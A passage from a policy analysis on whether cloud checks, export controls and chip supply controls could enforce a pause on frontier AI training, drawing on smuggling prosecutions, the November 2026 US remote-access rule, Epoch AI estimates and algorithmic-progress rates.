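Researchers have tested how well a provider can recognise training from the billing and hardware-use data it already holds. Policy papers repeat a figure of 95% accuracy in identifying AI training across ten types of neural network. Ansari takes it from *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues. The classifiers were trained on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains monitoring records from a research cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their inputs included power consumption, network bandwidth, and how heavily each chip's cores and memory were used.

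Students and researchers on a university cluster have no reason to disguise their jobs, which are far smaller than a frontier run. Ansari rates the method as ready for use with cooperative customers but notes that nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion. A customer might disguise a training job, for instance by adding pointless work or changing its rhythm. RAND researchers have proposed also measuring the share of a chip's instructions that are multiply-accumulate operations, because neural networks consist largely of these operations. It is also unknown whether a customer could hide that share at a tolerable cost.

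Even without evasion, a classifier that is right 95% of the time could give a regulator many false alarms and miss some runs. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs a year, 50 of them training runs that the law covers, and the classifier is equally accurate on both kinds. It would flag about 48 of the 50 covered runs and about 48 of the other 950 jobs, so half of its alarms would be false. The provider could handle these by phoning all 96 customers to ask what they were doing. Under a pause, the two or three missed runs would be the greater worry, particularly if their owners had tried to hide them.

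Electricity use can help detect AI training from further away. Training the language model BLOOM drew about 150 kilowatts on average. The 2,900 chips needed for a run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days would draw 20 to 27 times as much, not counting cooling, and training runs usually sustain their power draw for weeks. But climate simulations and financial models can also keep a cluster busy for weeks, and no one can tell them apart from training with a power meter alone. According to Ansari, no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detection by power use.

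Customers can also use more than one provider. One proposal would have each provider add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at a set fraction of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and the warning comes at half of it, a customer who splits a run evenly among three providers uses about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP at each and triggers no warning. Ansari reports that workload classifiers also lose accuracy when training is spread across providers. Splitting a run is technically harder because the parts must exchange updates over slower connections, but a company could also move to another provider after a refusal. To fix this, providers would need to report each customer's total to one place under the same verified identity, which they do not do now.

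Google, Meta and Microsoft train on chips they own, so a rule that relied on cloud providers to refuse large jobs would require these companies to refuse their own. For them, a cloud check is effectively a developer rule and needs an outside inspector. The hypothesis that cloud checks bind firms by denying them compute is plausible for tenants such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but weak for the companies they rent from.

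### How Chinese firms came to rent American chips

The best real-world record of cloud checks comes from US export controls on Chinese companies. These controls have quite different purposes from a pause. A US rule that took effect in November 2023 required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself was elsewhere. The rule also covered goods "for an entity" of this kind, but it did not state whether that included chips whose computing power a Chinese company only rented.

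The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, had long advised that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's analysis. A legal commentary in National Law Review (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of advanced American chips, far beyond what their economies would suggest, while demand in China fell. Operators built data centres in these countries to sell computing power to Chinese customers. Smugglers probably took some of the chips onward as well, but many customers did not need smuggled chips because renting appeared to be lawful.

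The Biden administration tried to deal with this in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, sorted countries into tiers, and controlled the export of the weights (the trained numbers) of some models. It would have exempted small orders, up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP) per customer per year. TPP, the US government's measure of chip power, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does close to 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800, so the allowance came to roughly 1,700 H100s.

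In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. No replacement came for eighteen months. The rule remained in the regulations but was not enforced, and lawyers disagreed about how much of the older law still applied. A year after the announcement, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, added to the confusion by finding that the announcement itself counted as a rule and could not formally take effect until the government submitted it to Congress (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*).

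In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued on 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement still applied to Chinese-owned companies wherever they were. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Shenzhen company needed a licence to buy the chips, just as its parent did. But BIS did not mention renting chips, and it told "bona fide" data-centre operators that they need not stop using the chips they had "until further notice". Rosenbaum and Levitt note that BIS did not define a bona fide operator.

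Nvidia set its own limit in early November 2026, telling data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. An operator with 20,000 H100s could still have rented 9,800 of them to Chinese customers, more than three times the number needed to complete a 10^25 FLOP run in 100 days.

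### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS released a new rule in mid-November, and it took effect on 19 November 2026. Its central provision requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows they are for a data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The same requirement applies to data centres with customers from Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. National Law Review converts the threshold into 758 H100s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips.

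The limit applies to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined. With 757 H100s, just below the limit, running at 40% utilisation, they could perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, a quarter of the EU's threshold. In a full year they could reach about 9.6 × 10^24, just short of that threshold. A single site below the limit could therefore support a good deal of ordinary business, but not the training of a frontier model in a reasonable time.

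Several provisions target loopholes in earlier controls. BIS counts the combined capacity of "linked data centres" that share work as a single whole, even if their only connection is digital. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the control also covers later changes of use. An operator that bought its chips for local customers and later rents them to Chinese customers above the threshold needs a licence at that point, even if it took no part in the original import. Building the chips into a foreign-made machine doesn't exempt operators either.

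A chip seller must obtain the data centre's customer checks and be able to show them to BIS. These checks must establish whether a Chinese company directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. Not asking usually protects a seller, but here it counts against them. A data centre that does not cooperate risks losing its chip supply, even though it need not fear a foreign inspector.

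It is unclear whether suppliers can make this work. WilmerHale points out that a data centre's customer may raise no concerns itself but train or provide models for a Chinese company, so the checks may have to follow several steps of resale. A Chinese company could also rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites and join them to train one model. The sites might then count as linked, but each operator would see only its own small customer. Workload monitoring has the same gap, and the rule gives providers no shared register in which to find the other nine sites.

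The rule also requires a licence for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. This exemption doesn't cover the limit on renting to Chinese companies, so an American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence but needs one if it knows that Chinese customers there will use more than 12 million TPP. The rule exempts computing for "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or posts for shoppers and social-media users, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

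BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule at the same time, including the control on model weights, so the export rules again apply mainly to chip counts. A Chinese company that has trained a model on rented chips can send it home over the internet. The control on weights, though unenforced, was one of the few American rules aimed at what leaves a data centre.

The new rule also has a large geographical gap. As National Law Review notes, chips in an American data centre have not been exported, so the rule does not cover a Chinese company that rents them there. It therefore restricts a data centre in Johor more tightly than one in Virginia. The identity checks in Executive Order 14110 would have covered foreign customers of American cloud companies, but they were dropped when the order was revoked. American providers may still turn such customers away for other reasons, and the government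 can presumably ask them to.

The rule's legal basis is also open to challenge. BIS claims that the 2023 rule already covered a Chinese company that used more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely, and it urges companies that broke that rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls some of the agency's claims about past deployments "contestable". Officials had earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given BIS explicit power over remote access. The House passed the bill, but it never became law. WilmerHale reads that history as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new statute, and a court might see it the same way.

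### Firms with a government behind them

A Chinese company without assets in the United States has little to fear from an American fine, so the November rule puts pressure on others. The chip seller can lose its export privileges, and the data-centre operator can lose its supply. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the Commerce Department also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence rules or the addition of offenders to its trade blacklist. In the theory's terms, the suppliers and their governments face deterrence, while the Chinese company faces denial.

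For three years the Chinese companies mostly behaved as one would expect of firms, using a route that was open and apparently legal. They still cared about American rules despite their government's protection, at least while compliance demanded little of them. But that protection limited what anyone could do to them once they had found a gap, and it gave their case a diplomatic weight that a small group would never have. China's foreign ministry called the November rule "economic coercion" and promised measures in response, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have held back restrictions on one Singapore company, Megaspeed, to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule and directed BIS to issue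 it, an unusual way for an agency to announce its own regulation.

Governments other than China's also protect their firms in this way. The European proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would concern two American companies, and Bloomberg warns that they could raise tensions with Washington, where Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. The Commission can restrict access to a market the companies want, whereas the United States lacks that leverage over many Chinese developers. But a firm's home government can still protect it by threatening tariffs to prevent a recall. If a government does so openly, its firms are less likely to lose the market over a violation, which weakens the deterrent.

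The "yes" for cloud checks on firms in the table of hypotheses therefore needs a condition. The checks can deny computing power to a firm that has to rent from companies within the enforcing government's reach, but not to one that owns its data centres or whose own country can supply clouds and chips. A Chinese developer that loses its racks in Malaysia may turn to domestic hardware, which is slower and scarcer. The checks would then delay the developer, and how long would depend on how good that hardware becomes.

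The November rule is also a poor test of how cloud checks would work in a pause. Its limits depend on who owns the customer, so an American or Japanese company can rent any number of the same chips for any purpose. A pause would need checks on the size and kind of job, applied to every customer. The rule's provisions on ownership records, linked sites and presumed knowledge could be used for those checks. The first test of these provisions comes on 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, when operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold must have a licence to continue or face limits on future chip supplies. BIS will decide applications case by case, so the effect on Chinese developers will depend partly on how many licences Washington grants.

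## Court and trade records: supply controls on AI chips

The November 2026 rule was the US government's first serious attempt to limit rented computing power, but the government has controlled chip purchases since October 2022. Four years of prosecutions, customs data and press investigations show how well those older controls have worked. Nearly all of this evidence concerns China.

### How many chips got through

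Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and a third of China's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's capacity. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered the country, not chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

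Epoch AI made two separate calculations, because every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and also reach a buyer in China. The first starts from cases reported in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling.

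The estimate depends largely on the last step, which assumes a detection rate, the share of all smuggling that appears in reported cases. If 150,000 of the reported H100-equivalents really reached China, the true total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25% and 1.5 million at 10%. Epoch AI's main text uses a range of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, although one of its notes puts the upper end at 60%. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so the median relies on figures for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%).

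The second calculation covers the grey market inside China, where reselling the chips is legal, and multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The middle values on a logarithmic scale, about 75 vendors and 1,565 chips, give roughly 118,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which raises the estimate to 144,000. The real number could be far higher if there are a few very large sellers.

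The first calculation has a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second 700,000. Epoch AI averages the two, which narrows the interval. This is justified only if their errors are independent, but the calculations share several cases. Agreement with other estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates can share sources. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents, but he started from an estimate for 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. Epoch AI borrowed part of its resale model from the same CNAS work. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. It described these data as patchy and probably unreliable.

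Customs records provide a check that does not depend on vendors or informants. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Super Micro case described below, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Countries' customs records also differ for ordinary trade, and some servers contain no AI chips, so the gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't measure it.

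American officials seem to have reached a similar view. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* cites a Bloomberg report that operators in western China were building dozens of data centres with room for 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors. Bloomberg's sources said officials now believed that China had obtained at least that many. With the mix of chips Epoch AI assumes for Super Micro, 115,000 processors are equivalent to about 200,000 H100s. That is below Epoch AI's range, but the officials meant it as a minimum.

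### What courts have established

Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation run from Texas, led to the first conviction in an AI chip smuggling case, according to prosecutors cited in Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips in about seven months, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. At $25,000 a chip, the price implied by two other cases on Epoch AI's list, $160 million would buy 6,400 chips. Epoch AI counts 1,776 of Hao Global's chips as reaching China. The government seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

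Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong in connection with the scheme. Both pleaded not guilty, and The Wire China reported in March 2026 that they faced a jury trial in Houston.

The Super Micro case is more than fifteen times as large. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, a Californian company that builds AI servers: its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in Taiwan named Ruei-Tsang Chang, and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. The indictment, as summarised in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, alleges that they directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that most of these went on to China. It gives a figure for the servers that went to China only for a few weeks in the spring of 2025, when it alleges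 that at least $510 million worth did. At Epoch AI's ratio of price to speed, $510 million worth is about 29,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), and Chang was a fugitive when the court unsealed the indictment. Sun's plea does not prove Liaw's or Chang's guilt, or the full $2.5 billion alleged. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that Singapore is investigating possible false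 declarations about server purchases. It also reports that Singapore complained in November of limited cooperation from Super Micro, which the company disputes.

No prosecutor had charged Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, by late November 2026. The suspicion that its chips went to China rests mainly on a shortfall in the number Nvidia could find. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 could amount to 111,000 H100-equivalents, the second-largest entry on Epoch AI's list. They might also have been in storage or at a site Nvidia did not visit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

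The Department of Justice (2026) gave the government's account of the Megaspeed investigation on 17 November, in a joint statement with the Commerce Department. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, American agents inspected Megaspeed alongside Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), a law firm's reading of the statement, notes that the statement does not specify which rules Megaspeed may have broken or which goods were involved.

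It is disputed whether the "no sell" decision stopped the supply. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had permitted them, and Megaspeed says it obeys all laws. Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated national security warnings, according to MeriTalk. Nvidia's own vetting was also questioned. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November amid reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, and Nvidia has opened an independent investigation into the national security concerns. Supply controls depend heavily on such vetting, because the seller usually knows more about a customer than the government does.

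### Enforcement capacity

At a congressional hearing in February 2026, Congresswoman Sydney Kamlager-Dove said the Bureau of Industry and Security had only 11 export control officers checking on buyers abroad, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*. David Peters, the official in charge of enforcement, told the hearing: "Simply put, yes, there is chip smuggling, it is going on."

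Prosecutions have increased. The joint statement in November counted 17 defendants in six investigations since the start of Trump's second term. The cases vary greatly in size. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a Florida case with four defendants, and its *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Complaint Alleging they Illegally Shipped to China* describes a California case over chips worth tens of millions of dollars. In October 2026 federal agents arrested another man over servers worth $300 million. These were accusations when the department announced them.

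The departments also reported an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties compared with the Biden administration, but that figure covers every kind of export case. Peters said his bureau collected about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution in fiscal year 2025, and he cited large settlements with established companies such as the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials. That total is about a ninth of the cost of the servers in the Super Micro case.

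Peters suggested that fines should start at four times the value of an illegal sale. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a $100 million shipment might earn a smuggler $50 million. In the violation model from the theory section, a $100 million fine would deter that smuggler only if the chance of capture were above 33% (50 ÷ 150). A $400 million fine would do so above 11% (50 ÷ 450). If the chance is close to Epoch AI's median of 25%, only the larger fine would deter. If it is 10%, neither would. The model assumes that smugglers can pay the fine and that the authorities catch them before they profit. Smugglers also risk up to 20 years in prison, which probably deters many people whom a fine would not.

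The authorities have usually caught smugglers late. Epoch AI points out that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because one arrest can reveal years of earlier shipments. Prosecutors say the Super Micro scheme began around October 2023, and they brought charges 29 months later. Megaspeed has been under investigation for around two years. A frontier training run takes two to four months, so under a pause, a prosecution this slow would punish the suppliers long after the model was finished.

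Some warning signs should be visible earlier. According to Engadget, officials identified the Southeast Asian buyer in the Super Micro case as OBON, a Bangkok company, and said it lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space needed to run what it bought. They thought Nvidia should have noticed. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is "not a 'red flag' to be feared". Nvidia had a commercial reason to take that view, but many genuine companies do order servers before they have a building.

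### Where China's computing power comes from

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough breakdown of China's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025. According to Epoch, the reported diversions, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal about a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself. Legal imports and domestic production therefore total about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Adding the median estimate for smuggling brings the stock to about 1.9 million.

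| Source of chips in China, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling (Epoch AI's median) | 660,000 | 35% |
| Nvidia H20s imported before the April 2025 restriction | 220,000 | 12% |
| Huawei's AI chips made in 2025 | at most 200,000 | at most 11% |
| Earlier legal imports and all other domestic chips | about 780,000 | about 42% |

The first share falls to 19% with Epoch AI's lower figure for smuggling and rises to 57% with the higher one. The Huawei row uses American officials' estimate that the company could make at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, each comparable at best to an H100. Public figures are not detailed enough to divide the last row further. Few of the legal imports were licensed in the strict sense. Most were chips bought before the controls began, or models such as the H20, which Nvidia slowed down to stay below the limits.

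Those limits made smuggling attractive. Chinese buyers paid almost $18 billion for the H20s, or about $82,000 per H100-equivalent. The Super Micro servers cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent at the manufacturer's price, and would have cost $35,000 even at double that. This comparison understates the H20's value, because its large memory makes it better at running finished models than its peak speed suggests. But a company that wanted to train a model could get far more speed for its money on the grey market, from a vendor who was breaking no Chinese law.

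The controls seem to have kept China's stock small. China's estimated 1.9 million H100-equivalents were less than the 2 million that a single American supplier, Broadcom, shipped in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's count. Chinese companies would probably have bought many more chips without the controls, though nobody knows how many. The "no" for supply controls on states in the table of hypotheses is therefore too strong if the concern is how many frontier models a country can train and serve. It looks right for a single forbidden run, because the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would support more than 200 simultaneous runs of 10^25 FLOP at 2,900 chips each.

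Most of the known buyers were companies and brokers, and the evidence does not show that Beijing organised the smuggling. The government's main contribution was to let them trade. A determined state could add its own money and intelligence services, so it might obtain more chips than were smuggled through 2025. But other governments would try harder to stop it if they thought the chips were meant for a superintelligence.

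### The H200 rule

The United States has also loosened its controls on some of these chips. Since 15 January 2026, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have reviewed sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to buyers in China case by case. Previously they presumed they would refuse them. To qualify for this review, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, limits that the H100 also meets.

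The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order and that total shipments to China will not exceed half of the product's shipments to American customers. If Americans bought a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China, three-quarters of Epoch AI's median estimate for everything smuggled through 2025. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The Chinese recipient must check its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use, and the exporter must list remote users in China, Russia and several other countries. Once the chips are in China, the bureau must rely largely on the recipient to keep these promises.

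Under the rule, a Chinese company can apply for case-by-case treatment if the chips are going to Shenzhen, but, oddly, its subsidiary in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. The bureau expected the rule to add only about 100 licence applications a year.

Legal sales should reduce smuggling. Epoch AI reports that grey-market demand appeared to fall when the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, three months after imposing them. China then restricted H20 imports, so a sale may need Chinese as well as US approval. The newest chips are also still off limits. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of about 54,000, well above the cap, and the Financial Times found in 2025 that its sister chip, the B200, had become the most sought-after model on the grey market.

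Prosecutors announced the Gatekeeper case in December 2025, on the same day the administration said it would permit H200 sales. The Wire China noted that many of the smuggled chips were H200s. A supply control meant to enforce a pause would face the same commercial pressure for as long as the pause lasted, and the supplier's government would have to keep refusing a customer willing to spend billions.

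### What the record implies for small groups

No known case involves a rogue group that collected chips to train a forbidden model. This is weak evidence about whether such a group could do it, because no government currently forbids it and a group in Germany or Canada can buy H100s lawfully. The "yes" in the table of hypotheses therefore has to rest on price, scale and the chance of being noticed.

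Epoch AI lists three resale deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips, at $48,000 to $52,000 a chip. At those prices, the 2,900 chips needed for a training run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $140 million to $150 million, compared with about $73 million at the $25,000 price in other cases. The controls roughly doubled the cost of an attempt, which would stop a group with $100 million to spend but not one with $200 million. Prices might rise much further under a pause that restricted sales everywhere.

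The quantity alone is not a great obstacle. CNAS found that Chinese server listings that stated their stock offered around 1,200 processors on average, so three sellers could have supplied the whole order. One vendor told the New York Times of a single order for 2,000 chips. Large orders do attract attention. One for 2,400 chips triggered a mandatory Nvidia inspection, but Epoch AI still counts those chips as smuggled. Its list also includes cases of 1,600 H100s and 400 older A100s, so investigators and reporters sometimes notice quantities well below 2,900.

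A rogue group that buys chips once leaves fewer traces than a broker who sells them for years, so the known cases probably overrepresent repeat offenders. But the group would depend on brokers, and all the diversions that Epoch AI found went through middlemen. Middlemen often have businesses, homes and families in countries with working courts. Sun's guilty plea suggests that the threat of prosecution can work on a group's suppliers even if its members don't fear it, and the suppliers may then name their customers.

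Chinese buyers could also trade openly at home and install the chips in ordinary data centres, which most groups could not do. A group in a country that enforced the rule would have to hide the purchase and then hide a site drawing 3 to 4 megawatts, excluding cooling, for months. If the country tolerated the group, its position would be closer to that of the Chinese companies.

A group also needs far fewer chips than a country. By Epoch AI's median estimate, 2,900 chips is about one in every 230 smuggled into China. A control that lets 3% of the world's computing capacity get past it can still hold back a country that wants millions of chips. To keep 2,900 chips from a small group, the control would have to be far tighter, or brokers far more afraid.

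## Measurements of what a small group could train

The figure of 2,900 chips applies only to a run of 10^25 FLOP with today's training methods. The table applies the conversion formula to smaller and larger runs as well, again assuming 100 days at 40% of peak speed. Its two prices come from the smuggling cases, and current prices may differ.

| Training run | H100s for 100 days | Power before cooling | Cost at $25,000 a chip | Cost at $50,000 a chip |
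|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.3–0.4 MW | $7 million | $15 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 3–4 MW | $73 million | $145 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 30–40 MW | $730 million | $1.5 billion |

The group would also have to pay for a building, cooling, engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together, and the experiments that the formula leaves out. Renting would be cheaper. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, so at an assumed rent of $3 an hour it would cost about $21 million, less than a third of the lower purchase price. A group with $30 million could therefore rent the chips but not buy them, and a cloud company's checks would be the only obstacle.

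Existing models show what these sums would buy. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) cites an estimate of 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025. That much computing would take about 1,100 H100s running for 100 days, and the chips would cost $27 million to $54 million. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about ten times as much computing. The largest training runs have now probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

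### How fast the requirement falls

The computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls every year, which researchers usually call algorithmic progress. The name is slightly misleading because better training data may account for more of the fall than better algorithms. Published estimates of the yearly reduction range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold.

The lowest figure comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the study covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). At that rate, the computing needed falls by a factor of about 2.7 each year, which most writers round to 3. The study counted only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from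 a large amount of text, and left out post-training, the shorter stage that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason through a problem.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. They then estimated how much capability extra computing adds, using families of models that a company had trained in similar ways, and counted any further gain in newer models as software progress. Their main method gives a rate of about 6-fold a year, with intervals from 2 to 50 depending on the family. The result depends heavily on the estimated effect of computing, for which, as Scher points out, they had only 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama.

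Scher, a researcher at MIRI, used a simpler method. He took a series of scores on the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks from the firm Artificial Analysis. For each score, he found the least computing any model had yet used to reach it and drew a line through those minimums over time. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and an average of the lines, weighted toward the scores he trusted most, falls almost 60-fold.

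Much of the difference comes from what each estimate counts. Scher measured catch-up, the rate at which followers match what a leader has already done. He included distilled models, which learn from a larger model's output, whereas Ho and colleagues tried to exclude them from their main estimate. He also included reasoning models, which need less training for a given score partly because they use more computing on each answer. Followers also know that the goal is reachable, and often roughly how the leader reached it. A rogue group would be a follower, so catch-up is the right thing to measure here.

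Scher's answer is less certain, because the rates for individual scores range from 2 to 30,000 a year and one unusual model can change the slope of a trend line. A commenter on his post objected that Meta and xAI had used extra computing to train Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look like a breakthrough. Scher removed both models and still got 16 and 44. The commenter withdrew that objection and agreed that 3 was too low for catch-up, but still argued that developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks.

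Scher also compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the computing to train and scored higher. At that rate, the computing needed would fall about 40-fold a year, although two models cannot establish a trend.

Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 somebody would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 54 H100s for 100 days. The commenter predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 86 H100s for the same period. Current scores on the Artificial Analysis index can't show whether either forecast was right, because the scale has changed. DeepSeek's model scored 65.9 in 2025, while the best model in late September 2026 scored 58.

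Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found both slow and fast rates of efficiency improvement in the same data, which covered 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Methods shared across the field made computing 7.5 times more effective over roughly two years, or close to 3-fold a year. The computing needed to train the smallest model from a major developer that could reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold, or about 7-fold a year, from 36 H100s for 100 days to a single H100 for 72 days. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold, or about 90-fold a year. The higher rates come from picking the most efficient model at each date, whoever made it.

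Some evidence also suggests slower progress. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 saved versions of models to estimate the best score a model can reach with a given amount of pre-training. Curves fitted to older models still described newer ones on four of six benchmarks, and steady improvement was clear only in mathematical reasoning. These results are hard to reconcile with a 16-fold gain every year, though scores on a benchmark near its ceiling would also change little.

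Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of these estimates and guesses at a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. It calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The range seems about right for a group that copies others, but it is too wide for a government to judge whether a control will last one year or five.

### What the rates do to a chip control

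Suppose training a dangerous model today takes 2,900 H100s for 100 days. The table shows how many chips the same model would need later, at four of the estimated rates.

| Years from now | 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 16 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970 | 480 | 180 | 48 |
| 2 | 320 | 80 | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | 110 | 13 | 1 | 1, for a day or two |

After two years of software progress at the slowest rate, the group needs $8 million to $16 million worth of chips. At 16 times a year, it needs only 11 chips, which would fit in two servers and cost less than $600,000 even at grey-market prices. Smugglers' customers paid double for chips, but software progress offsets that in about eight months at the slowest rate and in three months at 16 times a year.

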